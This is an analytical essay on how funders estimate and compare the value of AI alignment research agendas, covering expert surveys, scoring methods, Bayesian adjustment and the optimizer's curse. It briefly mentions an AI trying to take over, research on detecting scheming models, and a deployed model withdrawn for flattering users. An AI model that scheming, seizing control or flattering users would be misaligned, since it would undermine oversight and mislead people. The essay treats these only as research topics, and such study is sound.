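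The 1.6% understates the probability of a catastrophe because it is a geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds, so a few tiny values lower it a lot. Some forecasters use this mean to combine different people's opinions, but when the simulations represent possible worlds, the probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean of their risks. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulations had a risk above 35%. Those alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the ordinary mean, already more than 1.6. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but thought that any single number was misleading and that the distribution was what mattered.

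If the inputs are independent, uncertainty about them doesn't lower the ordinary mean of their product. Another commenter noticed that multiplying the ordinary average answer to each question should give almost the same result as the simulations, and Bates confirmed that it gave 9.7%. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds, then switched to plain multiplication, which Bates admitted was "a tiny bit naughty". Much of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the kind of average.

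The most serious objection is to the independence assumption. In one commenter's example, one respondent, Aida, gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, and another, Bjorn, gives each 99%. Aida's risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Randomly picking one of their answers for each step instead gives a mean of 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because most simulations include at least one of Aida's low numbers.

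Bates tested how much shuffling the answers mattered by instead multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Respondents who were optimistic about one step tended to be optimistic about others, so shuffling had removed nearly half of the average risk. Bates thought an error of that size acceptable when people disagree by orders of magnitude, but called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs. The correlation is worth keeping if respondents have a reason to expect every step to be easy, but if they are just cheerful people, shuffling might improve the estimate.

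A few respondents also strongly affected the result. When Bates removed the most extreme answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Like Carlsmith's estimate, the simulations leave out other routes to catastrophe.

The essay's strongest point is that two situations with the same average risk can call for different decisions. Bates used the analogy of a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician. The annual chance of a fire is either 1% or 50%, so the owner should find out who did the wiring instead of preparing for a risk in between.

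The same is true of research. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 99% risk. The average risk is 50%, but by the log-odds rule a small push removes only about a twenty-fifth as much risk as it would if the risk were certain to be 50%. This holds only if researchers can't change which of the two worlds they are in. Bates's survey doesn't show whether they can, because people who disagree about a probability may be disagreeing about a fixed fact or about what developers will choose to do.

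### Finding the input most worth researching

A simple first step is to move each input from the low end of its range to the high end while keeping the others at their medians. The input that changes the answer by the largest factor contributes most to the uncertainty. In the LessWrong estimate, that input is the chance of success. Counting the researchers would be much easier than estimating that chance, but an exact count would only reduce the factor between the median and the 5% point from 120 to about 100.

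Bates looked for the survey question that best separated simulations with a risk below 3% from those above 35%, and recommended research on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. Respondents who considered themselves experts gave a 76% chance that containment would fail, compared with 57% for everyone surveyed. Bates attributed almost all of the difference between the experts' overall risk (29.6%) and the full group's (18.7%) to this question. On a log scale, it explains about three-fifths of the difference, still more than the other five questions together.

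Even an input with a wide range is not worth researching if no answer would change what the funder does. For a funder choosing only between alignment agendas, R is often such an input. The value of information is the expected benefit of choosing after learning the answer minus the expected benefit of choosing now.

Suppose a grant to agenda A would avert 300 microdooms. A grant of the same size to agenda B would avert 450 if developers are willing to use its method and 50 if they aren't, and the funder thinks these equally likely. B's average is 250, so without more information the funder should choose A. If the funder could first find out whether developers would use B's method, half the time it would choose B and avert 450, and half the time it would choose A and avert 300. The average is 375, so the information is worth 75 microdooms. If benefits are proportional to money, the funder should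 be willing to spend up to a fifth of the grant to get it.

If B would avert either 50 or 250, its value would still vary fivefold, but the funder would choose A either way, so learning which figure is right would be worth nothing.

Real studies can also be wrong. In the first case, suppose that interviews with developers correctly predict adoption 80% of the time, whether or not the developers are willing. After an encouraging result, B is worth 0.8 × 450 + 0.2 × 50 = 370 microdooms, and the funder should choose it. After a discouraging one, B is worth 130, and the funder should choose A. The average benefit is then 335 microdooms, so the interviews add 35, less than half of what a certain answer would add. They are worth buying only if they cost less than about a tenth of the grant.

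## Comparing agendas by expert scores

Few funders have time to estimate six factors for every agenda they might support. They can compare agendas more quickly by having experts rate each one on two or three qualities, usually some version of importance, tractability and neglectedness. The experts don't have to convert their ratings into probabilities, so one expert can cover a whole field.

### Critch's ten research areas

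The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch did this in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He scored ten areas out of 10 on how much contributions to them help prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a researcher learns by working on them, and how neglected they were in 2015, were in 2020 and would be in 2030. These are eight of the ten:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
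|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of AI systems and their makers | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (theory like MIRI's) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training AI systems that interact) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
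| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch thinks technical research helps most by preparing for what he calls governance demands, such as public pressure for AI to be fair. Companies find it harder to dismiss a demand as impossible once researchers have shown how to meet it. Interpretability scores 8 partly because it could let companies and countries check each other's AI systems, which would make cooperation easier. Preference learning scores 1 because he expects companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. He considers alignment research in general unhelpful because he thinks progress on it brings forward the release of powerful systems and leaves less time for treaties about them.

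Critch's helpfulness score covers almost everything in the six-factor formula except c, and it also counts harmful uses. This can make a middling score hard to interpret. Agent foundations gets a 3 because Critch thinks some of it could be extremely helpful and some could give harmful organisations more power. The table doesn't distinguish such an area from one that has little effect either way, so a reviewer on the forum was surprised to learn the reason for the score from the text.

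### What the commenters disputed

Paul Christiano defended alignment research in the comments. He argued that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. He couldn't tell which part of this Critch rejected, but suspected that most of Critch's unusual scores came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are. Critch's replies support this, because he attributed the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users. In the formula's terms, they disagreed about s, which has no column in the table.

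They also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose a system scores 50 for reliability and 50 for speed, both scores rise by 10 points a year, and new research adds 10 points to reliability at once. Critch assumed that companies release a system when it is reliable enough. If the threshold is 75, the research brings the release forward from 2.5 years to 1.5, but reliability at release is still 75. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh several qualities together. If the company waits until the two scores total 150, the research brings the release forward from 2.5 years to 2 and raises reliability at release from 75 to 80. Robustness research deserves a 1 only if companies behave roughly as Critch assumed.

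Rohin Shah's objection is harder to answer because he accepts Critch's goal. He wrote that most governance demands will require developers to give their systems some vaguely defined property, such as never deceiving people into thinking the system is human. To do that, developers have to train a system towards examples of the property and then make sure the property still holds in new situations. The first task is very close to preference learning and the second is robustness, the two areas with the lowest helpfulness scores.

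Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, questioned the favourable view of accountability. Regulation can protect established companies from competitors, so some demands for accountability will be unjust or useless. Critch disagreed with parts of Filan's analysis but agreed that researchers should support only the legitimate demands.

### The 2030 forecasts, as of 2026

Critch's neglect scores measure technical progress relative to what he thinks is needed, so the number of people working in an area is only indirect evidence of neglect in his sense. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from about 35 papers a year (0.5%) to about 1,290 (6.4%). Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 35% of safety papers over the six years.

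That fits Critch's forecast that interpretability would become much less neglected, though a score of 2 also requires the research to have achieved most of what is needed. In late 2026 Anthropic's team still didn't consider its interpretability tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The forecast of 0 for preference learning has the same weakness. Developers now routinely train models on people's ratings, but one company had to withdraw a model because it flattered users, which shows that the problem of learning what people want isn't solved.

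Critch expected agent foundations to stay neglected, and it probably has. He thought about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, whose leaders have since lost most of their hope that alignment research will succeed in time. His forecast for fairness is harder to judge. He expected the field to keep growing but hoped that people worried about existential risk would join it, and there is little sign that they have. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted mention race in their titles or abstracts, and none focuses on it.

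### A survey of 53 experts

Critch wrote his table with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers, whereas O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed many researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. For *Expert Survey*, they divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so, about half of them academics and most of the others from industry or nonprofits. They gave 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

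Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

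| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| 2 | Testing models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| 3 | Testing models for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
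| 39 | Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world that contains it) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11.0 |
| 60 | Analysing the features and circuits inside networks | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.2 |
| 76 | The geometry of the functions that training minimises | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 |

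Practical testing and monitoring scored highest, and general theory of deep learning scored lowest. Every area in the survey's category for interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30. That doesn't fit well with Critch's forecast that multi-agent learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, since the respondents evidently thought plenty of useful work remained.

The exact ranks mean little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth. The survey also produced no ranking for accountability, which shares the highest helpfulness score in Critch's table, because every area under accountability, fairness, ethics and privacy had too few ratings.

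Experts agreed most about detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. Sixteen people rated this area, and their answers had an average variance of 0.29 across the two questions. Experts disagreed most about building AI systems that people can formally verify, where the average variance was 2.80. Feature and circuit analysis had the second-highest disagreement, and its seven ratings of importance averaged 3.43 with a variance of 2.95. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would produce those figures, with an average close to neutral even though no expert gave a neutral rating.

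A different group of experts might have ranked this area much higher. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that excited them most. McLean asked what would most reduce existential risk, a much narrower category than disasters with 100 deaths.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area and asked them to rate areas they knew well. Experts may favour their own subject, and because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check whether these experts did. An area could also score higher because all its critics have left it.

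### Newer rankings

The closest recent equivalent covers AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts, 14 of whom took part in a scoring workshop, and gives separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, and a public collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by Irregular, the security company that led the work with the research organisation RAND, notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, and a single combined ranking would have hidden this.

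Standards for testing the security of AI systems came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells such tests and helped design the scoring. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured anyone's commercial interests, but a funder should still get a second opinion on that item.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate risks rather than research, and didn't ask how tractable each risk was. They do suggest a follow-up study of how well different remedies would work.

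### Why multiplying scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose agenda A scores 9 for importance and 2 for tractability on a scale from 1 to 10, and agenda B scores 4 for both. Multiplying the scores puts A ahead, 18 to 16. Relabeling the scale to run from 0 to 9 lowers every score by one without changing anyone's opinion of either agenda, but it puts B ahead, because A's product becomes 8 × 1 = 8 and B's becomes 3 × 3 = 9.

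For scores x and y, the new product is

(x − 1)(y − 1) = xy − (x + y) + 1

so each agenda loses one less than the sum of its scores. A loses 10 and B loses 7. When two agendas have similar products, the one with more uneven scores has the larger sum and loses more. Probabilities don't have this problem, because 0% means that something won't happen and 20% is twice as likely as 10%.

The ranking in the 2025 survey also depends on how the answers are numbered. Research on how language models reason scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, a product of 17.5. It ranked just above research on evaluation methods, which scored 4.14 and 4.20, a product of 17.4. If the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the products would have been 10.0 and 10.1, and evaluation methods would have ranked higher.

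Averaging the scores assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". If the experts who strongly agree think an area is ten times as important as those who agree think it is, the average greatly understates their view.

Scores also make large differences look small. In the survey, the best area is rated only 4.6 times as promising as the worst. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave research areas one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Making AI averse to seeking power got three dots for neglectedness because only a handful of people worked on it, and robustness to deliberate attacks got one because numerous researchers did. If the two fields had 10 and 1,000 researchers, logarithmic returns would make an extra researcher a hundred times as valuable in the smaller field, other things being equal, but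 the dots show only a threefold difference.

Asking people how far they agree also puts long shots at a disadvantage. Someone who is certain that $10 million would buy modest but measurable progress should strongly agree with the tractability statement, while someone who sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough, and otherwise nothing, should disagree, even if the breakthrough would be worth a hundred times as much. This may partly explain why testing did so well. It also means that a low tractability score is weak evidence against a long shot like ARC's.

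### What two or three scores leave out

The survey's importance statement assumes that developers adopt the solutions, so the scores don't reflect how likely adoption is. An area could score 5 on both importance and tractability even if no company would ever use the results. The two-year limit in the tractability statement lowers the scores of slow research, but neither statement covers whether the results would come before a catastrophe. The experts also rated theory before AI's recent successes in mathematics, which may have made some theoretical work much more tractable.

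Scores for separate areas also can't show how the areas overlap. Four of the top five areas in the survey involve testing or monitoring models, and all four depend on developers acting on the results. A funder who simply worked down the list would fund four areas that all fail if developers ignore the warnings.

### What scores are good for

Respondents needed about ten minutes for each group of areas, so a survey can cover dozens of agendas that nobody has modelled. An estimate like Christiano's for ARC takes much more work and usually gives one person's view. Respondents also suggested 16 areas that O'Brien and colleagues had missed. IAPS has already cited the survey in its advice to the US government on federal AI research, but about five ratings per area is little evidence on which to base a national research budget.

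Some comparisons don't depend on how the scale is labelled. If one person scores A above B on both factors, the product of A's scores will be higher on any scale of positive numbers that keeps the scores in the same order. In Critch's table, accountability scores at least as high as every area except agent foundations on both helpfulness and neglect in 2020. A funder who trusts Critch's judgement can therefore put it ahead of those eight areas without deciding what a score of 8 means. Averages across several people are less dependable because they also assume equal steps between scores.

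Wide disagreement in the scores can also show where a full estimate would be most useful. Twelve people rated research on verifiable AI systems and gave it an average of 3.92 for importance, but their scores were among the most divided in the survey. A funder could ask one enthusiast and one sceptic to estimate s, p, a, e and c, then compare their answers to see whether they disagree about the mathematics or about whether any developer would build such a system.

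## Whether the numbers should guide choices

Funders who have an estimate of how much risk each agenda would remove still have to decide how much to rely on it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that nobody should simply fund whatever has the highest estimate. He objects to taking rough estimates literally, not to using numbers in general.

### Why a rough estimate needs adjusting

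In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky compares two restaurants. One has three reviews that average 5 stars, and the other has 200 that average 4.75. Anyone who ranks restaurants by their average will choose the first, although 200 reviews are much better evidence.

The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. If a restaurant guide did the same, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

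Donors who rank options by unadjusted estimates can reach strange conclusions. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Acting on that guess would mean letting the child drown. Karnofsky also worried that a charity with a flattering estimate has an incentive to hide details that might lower it. An alignment agenda with a grand goal and a vague plan benefits from a similar lack of detail, since its evaluator will enter a high effect (e) and find little reason to lower the chance of success (p).

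His remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such projects usually are. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, the adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance.

Agendas probably differ by multiples, so it makes sense to do this with logarithms. Let τ be the standard deviation of the agendas' true values and σ the standard deviation of the estimate's error, both in natural logarithms. If an agenda's estimate is x times the value of a typical agenda, the adjusted figure is

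x^w, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

An estimate with five independent factors, each known only to within a tenfold range, has σ = 1.57. Suppose τ is 1, which puts 90% of agendas within a 27-fold range. For an agenda with an estimate 100 times the typical value:

- w = 1 / (1 + 2.46) = 0.289
- ln(100) = 4.61, and 4.61 × 0.289 = 1.33
- e^1.33 = 3.8

The funder should judge the agenda about 4 times as good as a typical one, which is 26 times lower than the original estimate. Halving that estimate to be safe would leave it about 13 times too high, and even dividing it by ten would leave it about 2.6 times too high.

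A lower estimate with better evidence can rank higher after adjustment. If another agenda's estimate is only 10 times the typical value but has an error of 0.5, w is 0.8 and the adjusted estimate is 6.3 times the typical value.

Karnofsky also applied the method to extreme promises, this time without logarithms. He assumed that the value of one's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that somebody claims a value of X without evidence, so the error is as large as X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which falls as claims rise above 1. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001.

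Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting but replied that neither a normal nor a lognormal curve fits such cases. The choice of curve matters a great deal for AI. If a few actions are millions of times as valuable as most, a normal prior rules them out before anyone looks at the evidence. With a lognormal prior, a larger claim always gets a larger adjusted value unless its error grows too.

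### Where a prior for alignment agendas would come from

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers. Nobody has measured how much risk even one alignment agenda removed, so a funder has to guess how much agendas differ. The guess makes a large difference, even with the error fixed at 1.57:

| Range that contains 90% of agendas | Adjusted value of an estimate 10 times the typical value | Adjusted value of an estimate 100 times the typical value |
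|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (τ = 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 27-fold (τ = 1) | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 720-fold (τ = 2) | 4.2 | 17 |

Estimates for many agendas would provide some evidence about how much the true values vary, because the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.86 and the errors 1.57, the true values have a standard deviation of about 1. But the funder is guessing the size of the errors too. If their standard deviation is really 1.4, the agenda with an estimate of 100 is worth 7 times as much as a typical one, and if it is 1.8, only 1.3 times as much.

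A former GiveWell analyst, writing in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), thinks this problem defeats the whole approach. The analyst accepts the adjustment for organisations that can compare plenty of past predictions with measured results, but argues that without such data, it solves a hard problem only if somebody has already solved a harder one. Karnofsky concedes that his own prior comes from intuition and that writing it down as a formula could make it less accurate. The analyst replies that this is ordinary good judgement, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound like a mathematical method.

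I think the analyst is right that the 3.8 has no special authority. But even a funder who rejects every row of the table can learn from it that a hundredfold lead based on five guesses should shrink a lot.

The choice of prior also explains much of an exchange about GiveWell in the comments on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. Jurkovic had written that if GiveWell wanted to save as many lives as possible, it would probably recommend only AI safety organisations. He attributed their absence to GiveWell's preference for conventional causes or sound data. A commenter replied, citing Karnofsky, that GiveWell doesn't take such estimates literally. The commenter was much more sceptical of very high figures for AI safety because GiveWell is wary even of estimates for global health charities, which are corrected by feedback. According to a statement that a reader quotes under *The best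 cause will disappoint you*, GiveWell calls cost-effectiveness its most important input but doesn't judge programmes by it alone.

Two people can accept everything in Jurkovic's linear model and still disagree about where to give because their priors differ. The model gives 10 microdooms per extra career, which corresponds to 80,000 lives. If the career costs $5 million, each life costs about $63, which is 80 times as good as GiveWell's $5,000. If GiveWell's top charities really are 10 times as good as a typical charity, the career's estimate is 800 times the typical value. With an error of 1.57 and τ = 1, that estimate shrinks to 6.9 times the typical value, so the top charities come out ahead. With τ = 2, it shrinks only to 63 times, so the career comes out well ahead.

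### The optimizer's curse

A funder who picks the agenda with the highest estimate has another reason to expect disappointment. Suppose ten agendas are equally good and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed on a natural log scale, with a standard deviation of 1.57. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate will typically be about 11 times too high (e^(1.54 × 1.57) ≈ 11), even though each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

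Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. It weakens when the options really differ, but less than they first thought. They had made an error in a simulation of three options, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction showed larger disappointments. For three agendas with errors of 1.57, the corrected figures come to:

| How many times better each agenda is than the next | Chance of choosing the best | How many times too high the winner's estimate typically is |
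|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 33% | 3.8 |
| 4.8 | 73% | 2.3 |
| 23 | 92% | 1.4 |

Errors that all the agendas share don't contribute to the curse, because they can't raise one agenda's estimate above another's. If the ten equal agendas share two of their five factors, selection typically makes the winner's estimate 6.5 times too high, instead of 11.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses, in a post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the optimizer's mistake is expecting the estimated payoff, not making a bad decision. If every agenda's estimate is equally uncertain, the Bayesian adjustment shrinks them all by the same proportion on a log scale, so their order doesn't change. A funder can then ignore the curse when choosing between similar alignment agendas, but not when estimating how much good the grant will do.

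The ranking of options can change when some estimates are much rougher than others, because a rough estimate is more likely to be far too high. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, one commenter raised this worry about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to the poor. Within alignment, this error could favour a long shot like ARC's agenda over work on monitoring that researchers can already test.

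An estimate for a single agenda may be subject to the curse even when published alone. Christiano's figure for ARC, for example, is for a job he chose over several others. If he chose it because it looked best, his estimate is more likely to be too high than one for an agenda picked at random, unless he had already allowed for this.

### One long calculation or several short ones

Three years later Karnofsky made a broader argument in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person combines a best guess for every step in a single model and accepts whatever conclusion it produces. The six-factor formula is a clear example. In cluster thinking, they consider a decision from several separate perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limit the weight any uncertain perspective can have.

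In his example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research to make space colonisation more likely. To allow for possible problems, a sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice and cuts the space estimate by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which it easily could be if the calculation includes billions of future lives. A cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one weak point in the space charity's favour, and gives an uncertain argument that something is 100,000 times as good no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as good.

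Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions for several reasons. One badly wrong factor can ruin a long calculation. Successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and limit the influence of outliers. People also know that their reasoning sometimes fails. For example, a drunk person who has just thought of an excellent argument for jumping off a roof should not jump, however large the claimed benefit.

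A cluster thinker might favour a grant to ARC because Christiano's estimate is high and ARC's bets are unlike those of most of the field, but might also note that three other ambitious agendas missed their goals. The decision might be the same if the estimate were 20% instead of 2%.

That seems too insensitive, because a tenfold difference between two alignment agendas is believable and a method that barely responds to it discards useful information. The weights a cluster thinker gives each perspective are also guesses, and they are harder for others to check. Karnofsky acknowledges much of this. He considers sequence thinking better for discussion, for understanding a subject deeply and for finding important ideas that sound strange. He at first resisted other people's concerns about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but he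 later came to regard them as extremely important. A rule that favours normal-sounding conclusions would have kept many funders out of AI safety when it was most neglected.

He therefore uses long calculations when investigating a question, but makes most final choices by cluster thinking. This division suits a choice between alignment research and malaria nets, where the estimates differ by huge factors and rest on very different kinds of evidence. It is less suited to a choice between two interpretability agendas, since track records and expert opinion may hardly distinguish them.

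### Motivated inputs

Karnofsky also observed that when people have to guess the most important inputs, "it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wishes". Doing so doesn't take much dishonesty. The invented agenda from the first worked example had a relative reduction of 0.5%. An enthusiast might raise each of its last five factors by 60%, to s = 0.8, p = 0.16, a = 0.8, e = 0.64 and c = 0.8. Few people could show that any one of those values is unreasonable, but together they raise the estimate to 5.2%.

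In the comments on Karnofsky's 2011 post, Amodei wrote that the language of expected value has a "dangerously seductive quality". Once people write numbers down, the caveats seem to disappear and they start putting the numbers into formulas, even when they know they shouldn't. He thought effective people mostly rely on a good feel for which effects are large. Another reader cited a study in which people who had to give reasons for their ratings of jams agreed less with professional tasters than people who just tasted the jams.

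Intuition can be just as self-serving, though. Karnofsky admits that people who rely on it may be choosing the answer they would like to be true. People who taste jam have also had instant feedback on food all their lives, while nobody has ever had feedback on which alignment agenda prevented a catastrophe. Amodei's common sense in the same discussion was no better a guide to the next fifteen years than many people's calculations. He judged that most of the extreme technologies people worried about were relatively far off, and that he was unlikely ever to face a real choice between giving to reduce existential risk and giving to reduce poverty.

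### What a funder gains by writing the numbers down

An enthusiast who writes down p = 0.16 at least gives a sceptic something to dispute. Soares and Carlsmith could trace most of their disagreement about AI risk to particular premises because both had published probabilities. Dewey's 10% for MIRI's work was conditional on the research reaching maturity, but he gave no probability for that. Readers could notice the gap only because he had stated the condition.

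Numbers also let people check their judgement against results. If a funder estimates that each of fifty projects has a 30% chance of reaching its goals and only three succeed, its estimates were probably too high. Forecasters have recently misjudged the pace of AI progress, and we know by how much because they gave dates and percentages. But a funder can check only some of the factors in its estimate. It can find out whether researchers reached a goal and whether developers used the result, but probably never how much risk that removed.

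A deeper disagreement is about whether funders can avoid using probabilities at all. Coverage Critic quotes Soares as writing that "you still have to cash out all your uncertainty into a credence" to act. The former GiveWell analyst denies this and calls many such figures "hazy probabilities". For example, when asked how likely it is that somebody will emulate a human brain on a computer within a lifetime, the analyst might first think 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

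Each of them is partly right. If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, a donor who instead gives $40 million to an alignment agenda, purely to save people alive today, is acting as if the money will avert at least one microdoom, even if they never do the calculation. But the donor doesn't need a precise estimate above that minimum, because the same gift makes sense at 2 microdooms or at 2,000.

The Center for AI Safety intended its models of programmes that bring people into the field to "support — not determine" strategic decisions. This caution was justified, because most of the assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. The modellers also hoped to help organisations find out why they disagreed, and differences in how much they discounted later research did turn out to be a likely reason.

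Saying that an estimate "supports" a decision can mean very little if the funder can ignore any result it dislikes. The funder could avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would change its mind. For example, it might plan to fund an agenda unless the estimate is less than a third of the estimate for the next best option, and to record its reasons if it funds the agenda anyway.

### How funders decided in 2025 and 2026

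Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of alignment research. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

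Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute that aims to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In the announcement, the funder explains the urgency and names the teams that impressed it, but doesn't estimate how much risk any of the grants will remove.

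By the same reasoning as for the $40 million gift, the grant to Resolution beats malaria nets if it averts more than four microdooms, and the whole $1 billion beats them if it averts more than 25, or 0.0025 percentage points of risk. Anyone who takes AI risk seriously could accept that without a detailed model. But the comparison with nets doesn't help decide whether Resolution was a better choice than sixteen agendas at $10 million each.

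Coefficient Giving staff do compare returns in some way. One of its grantmakers explains in the comments on their 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that an organisation may be able to use more money well but still fall below "our ROI bar on the current margin". Such a bar requires a judgement about the good done per dollar, whether or not anyone states it as a probability. Fellows on the technical team help with written investigations of possible grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

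The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead hires people from the community as temporary grantmakers. One of them wrote in the same discussion that these grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars using "common-sense models", for example that an organisation seems good and needs money. He asked why Coefficient Giving found it so hard to hire if this approach worked. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes much longer than responding to applications.

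A shortage of staff is a fair reason not to model every grant. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $2.5 million a month. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, averaging less than $2 million each. If a month of modelling made one of those grants 10% more effective, the gain would be worth less than $200,000, and delaying other grants would probably lose more value than that. A 2% improvement to a $160 million grant would be worth $3.2 million. A full estimate is therefore much easier to justify for the few largest grants, and funders are now making more of those. The OpenAI Foundation made no such grants in 2025 and expected to give $250 million in 2026 with a staff of two.

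A published estimate would also help people learn from mistakes. One commenter thought that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. If the funder had published its estimates of the grant's possible benefits and harms, outsiders could now see which ones were wrong.

### Spreading the money

Each extra dollar given to an agenda usually does less than the one before, so a funder has reason to support several agendas even if it is sure of its estimates. This reason is simpler than the one often given, which is uncertainty about the numbers. With logarithmic returns, the best plan is to divide the money in proportion to the agendas' value. If one of two agendas is three times as valuable as the other, it gets 75% of the money.

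Adjusting the estimates makes the split more even. With τ = 1 and σ = 1.57, an estimated ratio of 3 shrinks to 1.37, so the agenda with the higher estimate gets 58% of the money. Mistakes in the split also do limited harm. If the funder splits the money 75 to 25 between two equally good agendas, the loss is equivalent to a 13% smaller budget.

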